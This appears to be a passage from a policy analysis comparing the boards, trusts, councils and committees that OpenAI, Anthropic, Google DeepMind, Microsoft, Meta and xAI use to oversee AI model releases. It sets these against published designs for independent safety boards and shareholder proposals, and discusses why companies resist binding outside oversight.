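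The stake also means that the foundation could lose money if a release is delayed. A 1% drop in OpenAI's value would make the foundation $1.3 billion poorer on paper, equal to 65 years of the committee's hypothetical budget. The 2025 agreements bar directors from weighing shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions. This presumably covers the foundation's interests as a shareholder, but directors will still know how much of its charitable work depends on the share price.

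OpenAI's main step since the accord has been to sign up its four embedded assessors. Because OpenAI's announcement mentioned only the accord, Mowshowitz suspects that the company is retreating from the stronger promise Sam Altman made in September, though he hopes the pilot will lead to OpenAI keeping it.

### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board of directors has a safety and risk committee. The committee seems fairly new, since Anthropic had no designated risk committee when researchers scored twelve developers' safety frameworks in 2025.

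The Standard names two members, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. Narasimhan is a physician who has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, according to Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed him to the board of directors. Neither man is an Anthropic executive, so both are in a better position than a manager to question a launch.

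Narasimhan's experience is relevant because a drug company can't sell a new medicine until it has convinced a regulator that the benefits outweigh the risks. But the regulator has scientists who check the company's evidence. Anthropic's committee would need similar help to check claims about a model, and it is not known to have any staff.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the committee's charter, so the committee's powers are unclear. Under Delaware law, the directors could have given it the final decision on every release, or asked it only to read reports and make suggestions. The advisory role seems more likely, because the governance section of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, gives duties to several people and bodies but does not mention the committee.

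### Who decides about Anthropic's models

The version of the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 leaves most decisions with management. Staff write a Risk Report, which covers what the models can do, what safeguards they have and whether their benefits justify the risks. Other employees criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, then send the decision and the report to the board of directors and the trust.

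The trustees normally have no vote on models, but there is one significant exception. Anthropic might argue that its models add little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. If this argument "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board of directors and the trust must approve the Risk Report. The exception is well chosen, because a company can use this argument to justify doing almost anything its competitors do.

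The exception has two weaknesses. First, management writes the report, so it has a lot of influence over which argument plays a major role. If the chief executive concludes that a model's risk is low in absolute terms, the trustees only receive a copy of the report. Second, the board of directors can change the policy after consulting the trust, without its consent. The trustees could then replace some of the directors, but the company might have released the model by that time.

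The trust can also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for income. Reviewers may publish criticism as long as they don't disclose confidential information. Most published designs would give an oversight body this kind of outside help.

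The timing of the reviews is less helpful. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the directors and trustees, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The comments could therefore arrive 37 days after the trustees received the report, about a third of the usual gap between major releases. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the directors and trustees consider a report, and that it may require this later.

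Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and the public version omits important information. For now, most reports get outside scrutiny only if Anthropic volunteers for it or the trust requests it. Such scrutiny can be useful even when it doesn't change the conclusion. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods of one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low.

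Anthropic has parts of the three lines of defence, but it gives one person jobs that a bank would divide among different people. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and receives reports that colleagues have broken it. Staff can instead report to an executive outside the officer's chain of command, and complaints about the officer must also go to a director. Each year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures are good enough.

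In the same post, Mowshowitz relays an objection from Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode, who says that the second framework Anthropic has written alongside its scaling policy contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally. The scaling policy does cover some of this use by requiring each Risk Report to review internal deployment decisions made since the last one. These reviews are useful for learning from mistakes but happen too late to prevent them.

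### Dissolving Anthropic's trust

Before Anthropic listed its shares, outsiders could not tell how shareholders might overrule the trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights.

Requiring every founder to agree is a fairly strong protection, because any one founder can block the trust's dissolution. The shareholder vote may add little. If the founders' special share counts in that vote, its 50.1% is a majority, and the seven founders could dissolve the trust alone if they all agreed. If it doesn't count, they would also need support from employees or investors.

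Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests. Both groups have a lot of money at stake. NPR estimates that each founder's shares are worth more than $20 billion and that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold about $232 billion, or nearly $44 million each on average. They still might not vote for a dangerous release, because many of them joined Anthropic out of worry about AI and they would have to destroy the trust publicly to win one argument. But the trustees will probably consider the risk of such an alliance before they challenge the founders.

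Anthropic also has enough money to make its overseers financially secure. It has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. At the offering price, 5% of the company was worth about $55 billion. Anthropic is not known to have set aside any of the fund for the trust.

Since the accord, Anthropic has disclosed its safety and risk committee and gained a new trustee, Christopher Stubbs. It has the same December and January deadlines as the other signatories. Its existing committee could take on the accord's reporting role, in which case the company would mainly need to give it clear powers and an auditor.

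### Google's internal councils

Google DeepMind has two internal councils on ethics and safety. Its Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. Its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on extreme risks from very capable systems.

These councils have had some formal authority. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, tests are meant to give a warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The company then writes a response plan, which a governance body such as one of the two councils reviews and approves. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviews how the company applies the framework.

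A council that must approve a plan can slow a release by refusing, so the table lists this as a partial delay power. But the framework listed several bodies that could give the approval, so Google did not have to ask any particular one. The council members also work for Google. They probably understand the models much better than an outside board would, but Google can replace them at any time.

DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would limit Google's control over its most powerful systems, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. By then, Google had also closed its external advisory council after nine days.

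The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, has an audit and compliance committee that oversees risk and hears from internal auditors. This covers most of the last recommendation in the table, except that the committee also handles many other subjects. Under the accord, Google must now name the independent directors responsible for its AI controls. Google could give the job to this committee or create a new one with more time for it.

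### Microsoft's responsible AI bodies

Microsoft spreads its AI ethics work over several groups. The Office of Responsible AI writes the company's AI rules and reviews sensitive uses of the technology. The Aether Committee, which Microsoft set up in 2017, brings together researchers and engineers to give advice. Senior managers discuss the hardest questions in the Responsible AI Council, which the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, have led.

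Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) gives executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, the final decision on the most capable models. They receive a recommendation and the results of tests run before and after safeguards are in place. The procedure is clear, but it is run by management. The only body here outside management is a board committee for environmental, social and public policy matters, which gives guidance on responsible AI.

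Microsoft also shared a board with OpenAI, called the Deployment Safety Board. The two companies staffed it with their own people, so it had little of the independence that would make a shared board attractive.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on a more independent body for a different purpose. Some of Microsoft's rights then depended on whether OpenAI had developed artificial general intelligence. Transformer reported that an "independent expert panel" would have to verify any claim that it had, although it was unclear how the panel would work. This suggests that large companies will let outsiders make a very valuable decision if neither trusts the other to make it. Safety decisions rarely involve a second company with a reason to insist on an outside judge.

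Mascellino's list of the accord's signatories does not include Microsoft, so the December and January deadlines don't apply to the company. Microsoft has signed the EU's code of practice, under which a committee of directors or an independent body would normally oversee large-scale risks. Microsoft's existing committee could fill that role if its remit and expertise are broad enough.

### Meta's arrangements for AI models

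Meta comes closest to the published designs, but eight of its ten cells describe the Oversight Board, which rules on posts rather than AI development. The board's members choose their successors, work under published bylaws and make binding decisions. Under the board's charter, trustees can remove a member for breaking a code of conduct but not for a decision about content. The charter also lets Meta refuse a decision only when carrying it out could break the law.

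Yoshino and Lemos argue that the principles behind such a body are "eminently portable" to AI companies. Meta has not applied them to its own models. The Oversight Board can rule on an AI-generated video on Facebook, but it has no say in whether Meta releases the model that made it. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) commits the company to stop development or withhold a model at certain levels of risk, and leaves the judgement to Meta's leadership.

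Facebook's privacy committee is a closer precedent for a safety committee. In a 2019 privacy settlement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US regulator, fined Facebook $5 billion and required it to create this independent committee on its board of directors. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and removing one takes a supermajority of the board. The purpose was to end Mark Zuckerberg's sole control over privacy decisions, which he had because he held a majority of shareholder votes.

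The FTC's order shows that a company with a controlling founder can have a protected committee of directors, at least when a regulator requires one, but not that such a committee makes good decisions about models. Meta could copy the order's appointment and removal rules for the committee the accord requires, and could build on its directors' existing audit and risk oversight committee. It has not said publicly whether it will do either.

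### xAI

Elon Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX, which represented it at the December meeting. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) makes individual employees, called risk owners, responsible for particular risks, which is a version of the first line of defence. The directors' committee, internal team and outside auditor in the accord would be substantial additions.

SpaceX has recently shown that it can set up a committee of independent directors. Business Standard's *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger* reports that the investors Roelof Botha and Randy Glein are handling merger talks with Tesla, Elon Musk's car company. Their committee has its own advisers, two banks.

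Companies use such committees for mergers because a court may otherwise scrutinize a deal much more closely when the controlling shareholder is on both sides. Directors who release an unsafe model face no comparable rule, so they have less reason to create a committee and pay for its advisers. The merger committee is still a useful model for a safety committee because it has a defined task and independent experts.

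### Shareholder votes on AI oversight

Shareholders have also asked for some of these structures. In 2024 an investor in Alphabet proposed adding AI to the written duties of the board's audit and compliance committee. At Amazon, the trade union federation AFL-CIO proposed a new board committee on AI and human rights. Each proposal received less than 10% of the votes.

Alphabet's result understates outside support because its founders hold just over half of the votes. If they opposed the proposal, up to a fifth of the other votes could have supported it, which is still a heavy defeat. Many large investors prefer to let directors organise their own committees, and in 2024 they had seen fewer serious incidents than they have now.

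In 2026 a coalition of investors managing $1.15 trillion pressed Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). An explanation would help investors judge the company's controls, but it would not create a body with power over those controls.

In June 2026, shareholders of Shopify, an online shopping company rather than a frontier developer, rejected a proposal that it commit to respecting human rights and international standards when it uses AI. BetaKit's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026) reports that 86.14% of the votes were against it. The group behind the proposal estimated that 26.7% of independent shareholders had supported it, about twice the overall level of support. Shopify's directors had called the proposal a "solution in search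 of a problem".

Shareholder proposals may become less effective. EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) counts about 789 proposals at American companies in 2026, down from 951 in 2025. The share that won a majority fell from 14% to about 7%. According to Mr. CorpGov's *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission has also proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, which lets shareholders put proposals on a company's ballot.

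Microsoft is the most promising of the six companies for a shareholder proposal. It has no controlling shareholder, and in a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, it agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027. At Meta or Anthropic, a proposal that the founders oppose can't win a majority. Even a proposal that passes is usually only a request to the directors, though few of them would want to ignore a majority of their shareholders on safety.

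### Whether companies followed the published designs

A company's rules can match a published design without having been influenced by it. The governance section of Anthropic's scaling policy cites no proposal for an ethics or safety board, and the timing suggests that Anthropic's trust did not come from the best-known proposal, which Schuett and colleagues published as a preprint in April 2023. Anthropic introduced the trust that year after spending about a year looking for its first trustees, so the search must have begun before the preprint appeared. The trust's example seems to have helped shape the journal version of the paper.

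Anthropic took advice from scholars. The law professor Gillian Hadfield, who later served on the California panel that recommended licensed auditors, spoke with the company while it was designing the trust. She told TheWrap in 2023 that stability was a key concern. Such conversations may have shaped companies' choices more than published papers did, but outsiders have little evidence of them to check.

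The best-documented case of a proposal influencing a company is Meta's Oversight Board. In early 2018, Noah Feldman, a law professor at Harvard, proposed that Facebook create a kind of supreme court. Zuckerberg took up the idea, and Feldman advised on the design. His proposal was about speech, and the company saw it before the public did.

Anthropic has described its board of directors as the third line in the three lines of defence model, and the accord's layers have much the same structure. The influence of papers on AI governance isn't needed to explain these similarities, because banks and other regulated companies have used the model for years, and lawyers and risk managers could have brought it to AI companies from there. National Law Review calls the accord's architecture familiar from those industries.

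In the three lines of defense model, the third line should be independent of the people whose decisions it checks. Anthropic calls its board of directors the third line, but its chief executive sits on the board and also helps decide whether an AI model's risks are acceptable. An internal audit team that reported to the outside directors would fit this structure better.

### Which powers companies' overseers have used

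Anthropic's trust has regularly used its powers over appointments. It put Narasimhan on the board of directors, and in July 2026 it chose Ben Bernanke as a trustee (Anthropic, 2026). It has been slower to fill other seats, such as the one Jay Kreps left in May 2026, which was still empty in October. Finding a good director takes time, but adopting a power like this offers no protection unless its holder uses it.

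The trust is not known to have removed a director, asked for an outside review or refused to approve a Risk Report. It also advises Anthropic's leadership on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA, but outsiders rarely learn what it advised. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust. The company plans to publish such a report every year, which gives the trustees a regular chance to make any disagreement public.

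Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had twice requested delays and met no resistance. These requests are the only known use of delay authority by an oversight body at any of the six companies. The committee is not known to have ordered a halt against management's wishes.

Meta's Oversight Board regularly makes binding decisions, but only about content. Google DeepMind's councils may have held back models many times, but their decisions are not public. A company that wanted credit for such decisions could publish a yearly count of the plans each council approved, changed and rejected, without naming the models.

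Management has used its own powers more visibly. Mowshowitz writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company against Calvin's criticism partly by pointing to its delay of a model called Mythos. Such delays show that a company will sometimes release a model later for the sake of safety. They are poor evidence about its oversight bodies, because a chief executive with the power to delay a model is free not to use that power.

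### Designs that no frontier developer is known to have tried

Several of the proposals are untested at frontier developers. The reasons in the table are mostly inferences, since companies seldom explain why they did not adopt a proposal.

| Design | Closest existing arrangement | Likely obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| External board that can hold back models under a contract | Meta's Oversight Board, for posts | Loss of control; doubt about how much power directors can give away |
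| External board with one share and a right to consent to releases | Anthropic's trust, for electing directors | Loss of control; a new and little-tested legal rule |
| One safety board for several developers | The planned industry standards body | Secrecy; competition law |
| Permanent endowment for a safety board | Meta's payments to its trust | Loss of control; a bad board would be hard to close |
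| Separate board for internal use of models | Anthropic's later review of internal use | Slower research; secrecy |
| Right of a minority to force a second review | Anthropic's outside reviews at the trust's request | Delay; cost of a second group of experts |
| Central body that oversees companies' boards | None known | Too few boards to oversee; nobody to pay for it |

The running cost of a board probably explains very little about which recommendations developers have adopted. Meta's Oversight Board seems to have cost roughly $39 million a year, and even at that price a safety board would be a minor expense for a company worth more than $1 trillion. Obeying the board can be much more expensive, as in the earlier example, where a three-month delay cost a developer $100 million in sales, more than two years of such a board's budget.

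Companies' reluctance to give up control is a better explanation, and their reasons can be principled as well as selfish. Anthropic writes in its scaling policy that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. A company that believes this will hesitate to let outsiders stop its models when nobody can stop its competitors' models. The argument is much weaker against an oversight body that covers all the leading developers.

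Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties judge whether each frontier developer has made an adequate case for safety, and suggests that independent bodies could start on a voluntary basis. But Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. A shared safety board could begin with two or three companies that each agreed to be bound only if the others were. No group of developers is known to have made such an offer.

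Legal uncertainty is a real obstacle to an outside veto, but much less of an obstacle to a promise to wait for an external board's opinion. Companies also have reason to worry about secrecy, but OpenAI is about to give four outside organisations access to internal models and training data, and a safety board's staff could work under similar confidentiality rules.

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the voting and quorum rules of their existing bodies, and none of these obstacles explains why. Publishing the rules would cost almost nothing, reveal no technical secrets and change no one's powers. Either the companies see no benefit in letting outsiders check the rules, or some of the rules do not exist yet.
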